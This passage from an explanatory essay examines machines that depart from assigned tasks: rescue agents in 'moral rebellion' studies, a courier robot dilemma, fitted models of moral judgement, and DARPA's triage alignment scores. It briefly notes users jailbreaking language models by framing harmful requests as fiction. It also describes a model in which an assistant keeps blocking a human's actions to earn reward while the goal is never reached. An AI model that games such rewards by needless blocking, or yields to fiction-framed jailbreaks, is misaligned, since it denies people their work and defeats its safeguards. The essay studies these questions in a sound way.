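- **Dutiful:** Allowed(s, v) and CanStillSucceed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s)

"Allowed" means the victim is not inside a hazard zone. "CanStillSucceed" means the vehicle can still reach the assigned victim before the deadline if it goes to the other victim first. The dutiful agent is also limited to one such detour per mission. As written, the utilitarian agent's rule skips victims inside hazard zones too, so the agent differs from the utilitarian-deontic agent only in that it will drive through hazards on the way.

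Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare five agents in an example with three victims, John, Sheila and Max. The user assigns each agent to rescue John, and there are hazards on the direct route to him. The amoral agent drives through the hazards towards him. The utilitarian agent starts on the same route, but when it notices Sheila it crosses more hazards to fetch her and misses John's deadline. The deontic agent takes a longer route around the hazards and reaches John in time. The utilitarian-deontic agent also avoids the hazards, but it goes to Sheila first and is too late to save John. The dutiful agent works out that John would die if it fetched Sheila, so it leaves her and collects him. It has then met its commitment and is free to rescue Max.

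### What happened in 1,000 rescues

Each agent attempted the same 1,000 randomly generated scenarios under two conditions. In the first, a move into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. The amoral agent completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues and the deontic agent 81.3%, even though completing them was the amoral agent's only aim. The route through the hazards was shorter but often took more time, so breaking the rule was also a poor way to complete the rescues.

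The second condition removed this time penalty but still counted each move into a hazard as a violation:

| Agent | Picks up others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed, no time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 0.633 |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 0.507 |
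| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 0.811 |

The amoral agent's result was perfect because the grid is small enough that no trip between cells takes more than 38 moves, and the deadline is 45. The deontic agent's advantage in the first condition therefore came from the penalty for entering hazards.

Avoiding hazards can also prevent rescues. The deontic and dutiful agents fail about 19% of their assigned rescues in both conditions, and a likely reason is that some assigned victims are inside hazard zones. The zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells (20%), and an agent that never enters them cannot reach anyone there. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not give this explanation, but if it is right, these agents leave people to die in a fire because the rules forbid entering it. Many human rescuers would think that saving a life can outweigh that rule.

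The dutiful agent did well on the other measures. With the time penalty, it completed 81.2% of its assigned rescues, about the same as the deontic agent, and rescued more people on average than any other agent. Without the penalty, it rescued 1.540 people per scenario, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that preserving commitments is a separate dimension of moral rebellion, because it made a large difference between two agents with otherwise identical principles.

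### Moral theories or planning horizons?

Oddly, an agent built to improve rescue outcomes saves fewer people than one that puts its assignment first. The published scoring rule suggests why, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not report the analysis that follows.

Suppose the vehicle is on its way to John, and a detour to pick up Sheila would take 12 time units and involve no hazards. Having a victim on board adds 50 points and the time subtracts 12, so the projected state is 38 points better than the present one, and the utilitarian agent accepts the detour. If the detour makes John's rescue impossible, his death should eventually subtract 100 points. But the projection stops once Sheila is on board, while John is still alive, so the calculation omits his later death.

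In this experiment, the scoring does little to discourage the agent from making detours. The time penalty could cancel the 50 points only if a detour took at least 50 units, and all the victims' deadlines pass after 45. Because the deadlines pass at the same moment, nobody has died while there is still anyone to pick up, so the 100-point penalty for a death doesn't affect these decisions either. Unless there are hazards on the way that carry large penalties, the "utilitarian" rule amounts to picking up every victim who comes within five cells.

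Judging by the rules, most of the utilitarian agent's failures to rescue John, its assigned victim, probably happen because the vehicle is full. A second detour fills it, and it then has no room for John until it has been to the safe haven. Delay from a single detour is a less likely cause. Without the time penalty, going to someone five moves off the route and back adds at most 10 moves, which can make the vehicle late only if John is more than 35 moves away, almost the full distance between opposite corners. The dutiful agent may pick up only one extra person, so it always has room for John. Its advantage may therefore owe as much to this limit as to the feasibility test, but the experiment includes no agent with only one of these features.

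A utilitarian would still count John's death and the lack of space in the vehicle, because utilitarianism includes consequences that come after the next victim is on board. The experiment therefore compares how far ahead each agent plans at least as much as it compares moral theories.

A longer horizon would not remove every difference between the theories. Suppose the agent applied the same score at the end of the mission, when it has delivered everyone it could and the others have died. Leaving out time and hazards, the possible results with three victims include:

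- **John and Max rescued, Sheila dead:** 200 − 100 = 100
- **Sheila and Max rescued, John dead:** 200 − 100 = 100
- **John rescued, Sheila and Max dead:** 100 − 200 = −100

A far-sighted utilitarian agent would have no reason to prefer the first result to the second, because the score does not depend on whom the user assigned. The dutiful agent would insist on saving John. If only the second and third results were possible, the utilitarian agent would save Sheila and Max, and the dutiful agent would save John alone. The averages show little of this disagreement, because the dutiful agent both kept more of its commitments and rescued more people than the utilitarian-deontic agent. A better test would use scenarios in which keeping the commitment means saving fewer people, and would give every agent the same foresight.

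### Blood and routine mail

Under the feasibility test, the courier robot treats the stranger in version A, because the delivery can still succeed after the stop, but drives on in version B, because the blood would be late. The first of the three medics in the opening section decided the same way. The short-sighted utilitarian rule would have the robot stop in both versions, since subtracting the 10 or 20 minutes of treatment from 50 leaves a score above zero.

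Suppose the van in version B is carrying routine mail, and minute 40 is when the office mailroom closes. The numbers are the same, so the feasibility test gives the same answer, and the robot drives past an injured person to deliver some letters on time. Hardly anyone would accept this. A rule that protects every commitment equally leaves out Ross's distinction between a trivial promise and a serious one. The dutiful agent lets no amount of good to others outweigh its assignment, while the utilitarian score gives the assignment no weight. Ross's view lies between the two, and none of the five agents represents it.

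The rule has another strange result when the assigned task has already failed. Suppose roadworks have delayed the van so much that it will miss the mailroom's closing time even without a detour. No detour leaves the robot able to deliver on time, so the condition, taken literally, forbids the robot to stop for anyone. A sensible version would forbid only detours that make the outcome of the assigned task worse.

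The test also treats success as either certain or impossible. On the grid, the agent knows what each move requires, whereas the medic has only rough estimates. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that further research would be needed for an agent that accepts, for example, a 95% chance of obeying a directive.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 98 simulated dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards fewer. Its scoring method accounts for both probability and later consequences by evaluating an agent's whole way of acting over many runs, so a death after the first rescue would count. Designers rank the relevant norms, and each norm receives a much larger weight than all those below it combined. With two norms and the settings in the paper's example, the weights are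 200 and 1.

If timely delivery ranks first and helping strangers second, driving on scores 200/201. Stopping in version A scores more only if it adds less than half a percentage point to the risk of a late delivery, because a half-point increase loses 200 × 0.005 = 1, which cancels the gain from helping. Few medics could promise that with only five minutes to spare. Reversing the order makes the robot stop in version B whatever it is carrying. A designer could separate the two kinds of delivery and rank helping strangers below delivering blood but above delivering mail. Even then, a tiny extra risk to the blood delivery would outweigh the certainty of helping someone who is bleeding to death. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that strict ranking limits how well their method can represent dilemmas between norms of equal force.

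Some evidence suggests that people want a delivery robot to consider what it is carrying. AJung Moon's *What should a robot do?* (Robohub, 2014) describes a survey about a robot that needs a lift to deliver mail and finds a person waiting for it or already inside. The Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?* explains that the two cannot ride together for safety reasons. The survey's 12 scenarios varied whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift, and whether they were carrying something heavy, using a wheelchair or doing neither. Respondents ranked four options for the robot: let the person go first, do nothing, ask the person to leave, or explain its urgent task and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

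When the mail was not urgent, respondents wanted the robot to let the person go first and thought refusing to yield was the worst response. When the mail was urgent, they preferred the robot to talk to the person and thought doing nothing was worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a program, which they ran on a real robot. This was a pilot with only eight respondents, and the person in the lift would have lost a few minutes at most. The study supports the modest claim that a commitment's urgency should affect how firmly a machine keeps it, but it cannot show how urgent a delivery must be before a robot should leave an injured person.

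### Is it safe to let a machine depart from its orders?

A robot that can set aside its instructions to help an injured person may do so by mistake or because someone has tricked it. It may mistake someone sleeping on the verge for a casualty, and thieves who know that it stops for injured people can lie down beside the road and wait for it. Mirsky describes a similar weakness in language models, whose users sometimes get past safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction. People may use a system's ability to disobey to get around its own safeguards, so that ability needs protection too. Leaving the assigned task also raises the question of who is responsible if the decision goes wrong, and people may lose trust in a machine that acts against their intuitions even when the result is good.

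Mirsky supports intelligent disobedience but wants to limit it at first. Mirsky argues that designers should set clear boundaries and keep ultimate control, and that research should begin with cases where the machine and its human teammates fully share their objectives, as with guide robots. The robot courier is not such a case, because the hospital and the stranger want different things from it.

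Rewarding a machine only for preventing harm creates a related danger. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a human who proposes actions and an assistant that can only obey or block them. Only the assistant can recognise harmful actions. It gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one, but gains nothing when the human reaches the goal. Hornig and Mirsky find that the best play by both sides reaches the goal if it is reachable from the starting state. But the model also contains "safety traps", groups of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads back into the group. There the assistant can keep collecting points for blocking harmful actions while the human never reaches the goal. The model assumes that the assistant judges harm correctly and that the surroundings do not change, neither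 of which holds on a road.

This strengthens the case for commitment preservation. If the robot stops in version A for someone who turns out to be asleep, it loses some spare time but still delivers the blood, provided its estimates are right. The rule limits the harm a mistake can do to the person who gave the order. That protection may justify occasionally failing to help a stranger when helping would have been justified if the robot is carrying blood, but it is worth much less if the robot is carrying mail. Human medics also differ on when to leave one casualty for another, and a later section discusses an attempt to measure this as a tendency to "search or stay".

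Strict obedience to an assigned task is also unsafe. Rosen and colleagues trained a program only to reach its destination in a trolley problem from *MoralityGym*, where a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. On a ranking of norms that puts minimising harm to humans first, the program scored 0.037 out of 1, while random moves scored 0.297. A program that was also penalised for breaking those norms scored 0.935.

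Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, defend a machine's refusal to do a task when it can give reasons. In one of their examples, a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The second patient's own robot is not nearby, so the nurse robot goes to help instead of fetching the water. They argue that a machine should have to justify such a refusal by showing why it could not have decided otherwise. The dutiful agent could do this fairly easily, since anyone can check whether 10 minutes plus 25 minutes is less than 40.

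Slavkovik and colleagues also specify when a person may overrule the machine. A user who accepts liability can override a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds or to protect the user, but not one that protects other people from danger. They put the nurse robot's refusal in this last group. If the hospital orders the courier to drive on, it is not clear which rule applies. The hospital can override the courier's refusal if leaving the stranger counts as unethical, but not if it counts as dangerous to someone else. In version B, stopping also endangers the hospital patient. The nurse robot's decision is easier because the first patient can wait for the water.

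In many real cases the best response would be to tell someone. The survey respondents wanted the robot with urgent mail to start a conversation, and Mirsky's final step includes asking for clarification. The medic in the courier case has a telephone, but the agents on the rescue grid cannot contact anyone. There are also no other rescuers, so every victim the agents leave behind has to wait for them to come back.

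Adding a "report" action would not be enough, because the scoring rule would give the agents no reason to use it. Suppose reporting Sheila's position takes one time unit and brings another crew to her 15 units later. At the end of the report, nobody new is on board or in the safe haven, so the projected state scores one point lower than the present one. An agent that follows the score would never make the report, even if it would save Sheila and delay John's rescue by only one time unit. The projection would have to continue until the other crew arrived, and the agent would need to estimate how likely they were to come.

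A courier can telephone the hospital while treating the stranger, or call an ambulance while driving on, so calling need not mean halting to wait for a new order. The drones in *R-HTN* that halted and waited reached the fewest destinations.

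## Can a formula fitted to people's choices capture how they judge?

The rescue vehicles in the last section followed rules that their designers had written. Designers can instead collect people's decisions and fit a formula that predicts them, so that the weights come from those people rather than the designer. The designer still has to choose which decisions to collect, and this choice matters because what people do in an emergency can differ from what they say they would do, and both can differ from what they endorse after thinking it over.

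### An errand and a man in a doorway

One well-known experiment on helping strangers closely resembles the courier case. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to a nearby building to record a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. He was working for the researchers. What varied was how much of a hurry the student was in:

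| What an assistant had told the student | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| There are a few minutes to spare | 63% (5 of 8) |
| The room is ready, please go over | 45% (10 of 22) |
| You are late and someone is waiting | 10% (1 of 10) |

The head counts were calculated from the published percentages and totals. "Help" includes telling someone in the next building about the man. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the 10% represents one person. About half the students were on their way to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan. They helped more often than the others (53% against 29%), but that difference was not statistically significant, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed a real effect.

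When Darley and Batson interviewed the students afterwards, almost all of those who had been in a hurry said the man might have needed help, but many had not realised this as they passed him. Others seem to have decided not to stop, and they arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so helping the man meant letting someone else down. Darley and Batson write that "conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop."

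A formula fitted to these students' behaviour would give lateness a large negative weight in predicting whether a student stops. For students who kept going because someone was relying on them, that weight reflects a commitment, like the medic's commitment to the hospital patient. For those who never realised that the man might be ill, it reflects a lapse in moral sensitivity. Both groups walked past, so we cannot tell them apart from their behaviour alone. A designer might want a robot courier to give weight to its commitments, but has no reason to make it check the roadside less carefully when it is late.

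A record of who stopped also leaves out what the helpers did. Most of them accepted the man's assurance that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. A few kept to their own plan, such as taking him for coffee, and would not leave until he had asked several times.

These are reasons to model what people endorse on reflection instead of what they do in a rush. But reflective judgements are harder to collect, and people who explain their choices afterwards may make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

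### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Most fitted models of moral judgement use written dilemmas, which people can answer without hurrying. Traditional dilemmas don't show whether someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save five is following a rule against killing or simply prefers to do nothing.

Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI model in 2017 to separate these possibilities. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, explain how it works before proposing a successor. The model describes a person with three probabilities:

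- **C** is the chance that consequences decide the answer.
- **N** is the chance that a moral norm decides it, if consequences have not.
- **I** is the chance of choosing inaction, if neither has decided.

Suppose a norm requires the medic to treat the stranger, but stopping would do more harm than good overall. Let C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6.

1. With probability 0.3, consequences decide, and the medic drives on.
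2. With probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, the norm decides, and the medic treats the stranger.
3. In the remaining 0.35 of cases neither decides. The medic then drives on with probability 0.6 and treats the stranger with probability 0.4, which adds 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14.

The chance of treatment is therefore

P(act) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) = 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49.

This one number says little about the medic. Another medic who ignores consequences altogether (C = 0), rarely follows the norm (N = 0.15) and has the same preference for inaction would also stop with probability 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.49. Researchers therefore present each dilemma in four versions, which vary both the norm and the balance of consequences. In the courier case, the norm against stopping could be a hospital rule that drivers must not interrupt a blood delivery. The first medic would stop with these probabilities:

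| | Stopping does more good than harm | Stopping does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm requires stopping | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| A norm forbids stopping | 0.44 | 0.14 |

We can recover the three probabilities from this table. Changing the consequences moves the figure by 0.79 − 0.49 = 0.30, which is C. Changing the norm moves it by 0.79 − 0.44 = 0.35, which is (1 − C)N, so N is 0.5. The last cell is 0.35 × (1 − I) = 0.14, so I is 0.6. The second medic's table would have 0.49 in both top cells and 0.34 in both bottom cells, which clearly distinguishes the second medic from the first.

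The CNI model can therefore be used to detect differences that a single verdict doesn't show. However, C and N are the chances that one consideration determines the judgement alone, not weights in Ross's sense. When consequences determine it, the norm has no influence. The model also has no term for how bad the consequences are, so it needs a different C for each delay to fit a medic who would accept a five-minute delay to the blood but not a fifty-minute one.

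### Allowing for people who are torn

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer object to two features of the CNI model. First, it uses the same C in all four versions of a dilemma. A sacrifice saves five lives in the versions where it does more good than harm, but may only spare people mild discomfort in the others, so there is no reason to expect consequences to decide the answer equally often in both. Second, the model cannot represent someone who feels drawn to both sides, because whenever consequences are active, they alone decide the answer.

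The Conflict model estimates C and N separately for different versions and allows people to skip a dilemma. When the norm and the consequences favour different choices, the person detects a conflict with probability Con. The person then resolves it with probability Res, following consequences in C/(C + N) of those cases and the norm in the rest. Someone who fails to resolve it skips the dilemma. If the person detects no conflict, the steps are much the same as before.

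If the first medic has Con = 0.4 and Res = 0.75, and we leave out skips that are only guesses, the medic resolves a conflict with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Consequences determine the choice in 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of those cases and the norm in 62.5%. The medic cannot decide with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Adding the cases with no detected conflict gives a 48% chance of treating the stranger, 42% of driving on and 10% of remaining undecided. The chance of treatment barely changes, but some of the apparent decisions were forced.

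Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the model on large online samples. It predicted people's answers better than versions of the CNI model with a skip option, even after allowing for its greater complexity. In an experiment with 605 people, those who could skip felt surer of the answers they gave. When they skipped a dilemma in which the norm and the consequences conflicted, they usually reported feeling more torn than confident.

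Measures of conflict are still rough. In an experiment with 1,013 people, one group read in the instructions that at most 10% of answers to a difficult dilemma are usually skips, and the other read that at least 25% are. The first group skipped about 2% of the conflicting dilemmas and the second about 13%. People's estimated tendency to detect conflict also correlated only weakly with how much more torn they felt in those dilemmas (0.13 in the first group and 0.34 in the second).

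In one experiment, 787 participants judged a set of dilemmas, then read the answers of invented participants who criticised each other and decided whose work to approve. Only 82 endorsed the view that it can be acceptable to kill someone as a side effect of saving others but not as a means of saving them. Yet this distinction influenced the answers of every group, including people who had approved of the sacrifice in both cases or in neither. A formula fitted to their answers would therefore include a distinction that most of them did not defend when they had to choose a position.

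The dilemmas are also quite different from triage. All of them concern sacrificing one person to benefit others. Where a norm calls for action, the action is to cancel a sacrifice that an assistant has already selected. None of the dilemmas requires anyone to treat a stranger or keep a promise. The courier example above uses the model's arithmetic, but these experiments do not provide values of C or N for a medic on the road.

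### Agent, deed and consequence

Norms and consequences leave out who is acting and why. The Agent-Deed-Consequence model includes both, holding that people making a moral judgement consider the agent's character or intention, the deed itself and its outcome. In October 2025, the philosophers Daniel Shussett and Veljko Dubljević published a version in deontic logic, so that programmers could build it into machines.

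*How to Make 'Smart City' Technologies Behave Ethically*, NC State's account of its researchers' work, gives the example of a system that controls traffic lights. The system should let through an ambulance with flashing lights, but not an ordinary driver who has put flashing lights on the roof to save time. The signal is the same in both cases, and the difference lies in who is using it and why.

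Shussett and Dubljević also propose the model for social robots in health care. Suppose two patients on a ward call a care robot at the same moment and both report chest pain. One is telling the truth, and the other is lying to get company. The robot should go to the first, and all three parts of the model support this if the robot knows the facts. Now suppose the second patient, who has raised false alarms before, calls again, and this time the heart monitor shows a dangerous rhythm. The patient's record is a reason to doubt the call, but the patient will probably die if the robot stays away.

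The model identifies the parts of such a conflict, but someone still has to decide which part matters more. If each of the three parts can count for or against an action, there are eight combinations, and the parts agree in only two. The other six need priorities or weights. In version B of the courier case, even the deed alone counts both for and against stopping, because stopping is both a rescue and a broken promise.

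Assessing the agent would help a robot decide whether to trust a request. It is less clear that the robot should also use this assessment to decide who to treat first, since that could mean sending people to the back of the queue for being dishonest or reckless. Medics disagree on whether blame should count, and the next section describes attempts to measure this.

The deontic version was still a proposal when it appeared. NC State says the next step is to simulate scenarios, followed by real-world tests if the model behaves consistently. Dubljević argues that a formula is necessary because people can learn right and wrong from explanations but computers cannot. Language models weaken that argument because they take instructions in ordinary words, though a formula would still be easier to inspect.

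### A doctor with ten patients waiting

People may not use the same method for every decision. According to the theory of resource rationality, they use a simple rule when little is at stake and reason more carefully when a better answer is worth the effort. In *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024), Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which a doctor at an urgent care clinic has ten patients in line.

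The simple rule is first come, first served. The first patient in line never had the worst symptoms, so anyone who compared the patients would have a reason to break the rule. Symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. The gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both. One hundred people, 50 per version, rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to treat the first patient first and to treat someone else first. Three language models answered the same questions 50 times each.

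| | Treat the first in line: low stakes, high stakes | Treat someone else: low stakes, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6, 4.0 | 4.2, 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0, 6.5 | 3.4, 4.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.0, 2.1 | 6.5, 6.3 |

The third model, GPT-3.5, usually failed to give a usable rating. When the stakes were higher, people found it less acceptable to follow the queue and more often chose a sicker patient when asked whom the doctor should treat first. GPT-4 also rated following the queue as less acceptable when the stakes were higher, but when asked to name a patient, it always chose the first in line. From its ratings alone, it would have seemed to handle the case much as people did. All three models are now old, and a later section covers how current ones choose between patients.

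The human results fit resource rationality, but one formula could also produce them without people switching from a rule to careful reasoning. Suppose everyone always compares the patients, harm grows with the square of severity, and jumping the queue carries a penalty of 30. With low stakes, the first patient in the queue has severity 2 and the sickest has severity 5. Treating the sickest first gains 25 − 4 = 21, which is less than 30, so the queue order is kept. With high stakes, the severities are 5 and 8. They still differ by 3, but squaring them raises the gain to 64 − 25 = 39, so the sickest patient goes first.

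Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that someone may reason carefully and still reach the answer the rule gives. Varying the effort required would test the theory more directly than varying the stakes. If people save effort as the theory predicts, they should return to the queue rule when they have 40 patients to compare or only a few seconds to decide. But the line always had ten patients, and Wu and colleagues leave time limits to future work.

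### Learning weights from pairs of patients

Kidney allocation suits fitted formulas better than roadside triage does, because the patients are known, the relevant facts are on file, and a committee has time to discuss its policy. Researchers show people pairs of hypothetical patients, ask who should receive the one available kidney, and fit a model to the answers.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, explain that many such models give each patient a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. Some use only the differences between the two patients. Logistic regression then turns the weighted difference, d, into the probability that the person chooses patient A:

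P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If d is zero, the probability is 50%. Here is a made-up example with three features:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Dependents | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The total is 0.3, so the model gives A a 57% chance.

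Suppose the person chooses B. The fitting program then adjusts each weight in proportion to its feature's difference and to the size of the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on years gained falls from 0.10 to about 0.03, and the other two weights rise slightly. The new total is about −0.56, and the predicted chance of choosing A falls to 36%. The program repeats this over all the recorded choices until the weights fit them as well as they can.

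The fitted formula is easy to read because it shows how many years of life count for as much as one dependent. But it assumes that a two-year difference in waiting time matters equally whether the patients have waited one and three years or four and six. It also assumes that the importance of one feature does not depend on the others.

### Twenty people explain their choices

In 2024, Keswani and colleagues tested these assumptions by interviewing 20 members of the American public, who each compared three pairs of patients and talked through their reasons. The patients differed in up to six features, which also included obesity, working hours after the transplant and serious past crimes. Two of the pairs came from an earlier study in which many people had given different answers on different occasions.

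For one of these pairs, 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A, but like the three medics who all stop in version A, they did not all use the same method. One participant decided quickly because every feature that mattered to them favoured A. Another counted three points for A and two for B, and gave extra weight to dependents and years of life. A third dismissed the difference in waiting time as too small to matter and decided by years of life gained.

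Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a linear weight cannot represent. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. At least one described both rules.

The formula in the example cannot represent a person like that. Suppose having any dependents is worth 1.0 to them, passing five years on the waiting list is worth 1.5, and years of life count as before. In the pair above, A gains 1.2 for extra years of life and B gains 1.0 for having a dependent, so they choose A. Now suppose each patient has one more dependent and has waited three more years. Both patients have dependents, so dependents no longer favour B, but B has waited six years and A four. The person now chooses B, by 1.5 to 1.2. The differences between the patients have not changed, so the formula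 still gives A a 57% chance of being chosen.

The weight on one feature could also depend on another. Two participants thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. One gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. Most participants thought weighing features described their approach well, but they could only rank the weights, not give them precise values.

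Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours after the transplant should not matter, but later used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their answer. A participant who chose the patient with a dependent over one who would gain more years added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." If the program records only the choice, its data will not distinguish this answer from a confident one.

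These interviews are good evidence that people describe their reasoning in ways a simple weighted sum cannot express. They are weaker evidence about how people actually reason, because an explanation can leave out influences the speaker is unaware of, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. They also do not show how many choices a weighted sum would get wrong. When every important feature favours one patient, almost any method will choose that patient, so a formula could predict most everyday choices without resembling anyone's reasoning. Its errors would be concentrated in the difficult cases, where a committee would most want help.

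### Would richer models and more reflection be enough?

A richer model can fix some of these problems. If a designer adds yes-or-no features for "has waited five years" and "has any dependents", the formula will fit the choices of the person in the example. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weights, for instance by using a weighted sum only when a person's rules do not decide the case. Neural networks could fit almost any pattern, but it would be harder to check whether they had learned an acceptable reason or an accidental one.

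However, richer models need more answers from each person. If each of the six features has just four possible thresholds, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A choice between two patients can at best halve the possibilities, so finding the right combination takes at least 12 answers, even if the questions are ideal and the answers are consistent. The weights would still have to be estimated after that. Each interview had three comparisons, and some people changed their minds during the interview.

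A researcher could learn more by asking how many extra years of life would give the two patients equal priority, which locates the balance point more directly than another forced choice. But research on economic preferences has found that people can reveal different priorities when they match two options than when they choose between them, so the researcher would have to decide which answers to believe if the two methods disagreed.

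Reflection may help with that decision. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Keswani's co-authors, and Joshua August Skorburg have proposed a hybrid method, using kidney allocation as the example. They start from people's judgements about which features matter and how to trade them off, then try to correct errors due to ignorance, confusion and bias. The aim is to model what people would judge if they were better informed and more careful. Such a method would not copy the mistake of the seminary students who, because they were late, failed to notice a sick man.

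It seems feasible to correct participants' ignorance, and doing so can change more than the weights in the formula. Keswani and colleagues told their participants that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and several used that figure to set their threshold for waiting time. Confusion is harder to identify. The participant who changed their mind about working hours may have corrected an oversight or been distracted by a number on the screen, but a program that keeps the latest answer treats the change as a correction.

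Bias is the most difficult of the three. Some participants who were parents worried that this made them favour patients with dependents. Being a parent may distort their judgement, or it may help them understand what a child loses when a parent dies. Other participants thought that counting dependents at all was unfair to people without children. Nobody can remove the bias from these judgements without first deciding whether dependents should count, which is the moral question that the model was meant to help answer.

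Combining people's models raises the same question. The weight of 0.4 per dependent in the example might be one person's considered view, or it might equally be the average of someone who would give 0.8 and someone who would give nothing, neither of whom would endorse 0.4. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses the matter and tries to agree on a policy. The resulting policy would have a better claim to represent people than an average does, but the agreement would come from the discussion and not from the formula.

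Even a formula that fitted everyone's reflective judgements would start from a completed list of features. The participants who wanted to know more about the patients could say so, but the formula produces a probability from whatever is on the list. A designer could add a rule for asking questions when the probability is close to 50%, but this would miss cases where the probability is far from 50% only because the list omits an important fact. For example, a formula that recommended driving on in version B would still do so after the hospital had found another unit of blood, unless one of its features recorded this.

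## Can an algorithm take on the priorities of a particular medic?

Designers can build a system to decide as one trusted person would, instead of averaging many people's weights. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has tried this for battlefield triage in a programme called In the Moment.

Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme measure a person's decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies in how they decide, such as how much a patient's blame for the incident affects their ranking. They then adjust an algorithm to show the same tendencies and calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely its choices match the person's. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm, and the programme tests whether a higher score increases it.

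The case for matching an algorithm to a person is that, where a decision has no right answer, engineers can still train the algorithm to decide as a trusted medic would. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's definition of a difficult domain as one where trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and people face uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values. The programme's ultimate goal is algorithms that can make such decisions without human supervision.

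There may be a right answer even when experts disagree. If two medics treat different patients first, both choices may be acceptable, or one medic may have misjudged an injury or favoured a friend. An algorithm that copies a medic will copy mistakes and favouritism as well as reasonable preferences.

### Four tendencies

The programme's list of attributes has changed several times. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides from the programme's evaluation team, use four:

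- **Merit focus** is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, for example by treating the victim of an attack before the attacker.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far medics put their own safety first when danger threatens during triage.
- **Search or stay** is how far a medic goes looking for more patients in a mass casualty incident instead of treating the current ones.

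These attributes describe how medics behave, which may differ from how they should behave. The First Geneva Convention allows medics to treat one wounded soldier before another only for urgent medical reasons, so a military medic should not let blame or unit outweigh medical need. At most, the medic could use these two attributes to choose between patients whose needs are about equal.

### From answers to an alignment score

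Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how the programme measured two earlier attributes: the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives and the priority given to patients likely to function well after treatment.

Participants followed a combat medic through a series of events and responded to "probes", hard choices designed to bring out one attribute. One probe presented two casualties and five possible courses of action. People who gave high priority to saving the most lives tended to favour the casualty more likely to survive, while those who gave it low priority tended to favour the more critical one.

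Each answer gets a value on the attribute, and a person's answers together form a profile. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes, but they used fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve with kernel density estimation. This method draws a small hump around each answer and adds the humps together. The curve preserves variation that an average would hide, such as whether a medic always takes a middle course or alternates between extremes.

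They then compared the medic's curve with the algorithm's using Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution of answers, Q is the algorithm's and M is the average of the two, the formula is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score where 1 means a perfect match.

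Suppose, in a simplified example with only two kinds of answer, that a medic chooses to save the most lives in 8 probes out of 10, so P = (0.8, 0.2). An algorithm that makes that choice in 5 out of 10 has Q = (0.5, 0.5), which gives M = (0.65, 0.35), a divergence of about 0.07 and a score of 0.93. An algorithm that makes it in only 2 out of 10 has a divergence of about 0.28 and a score of 0.72.

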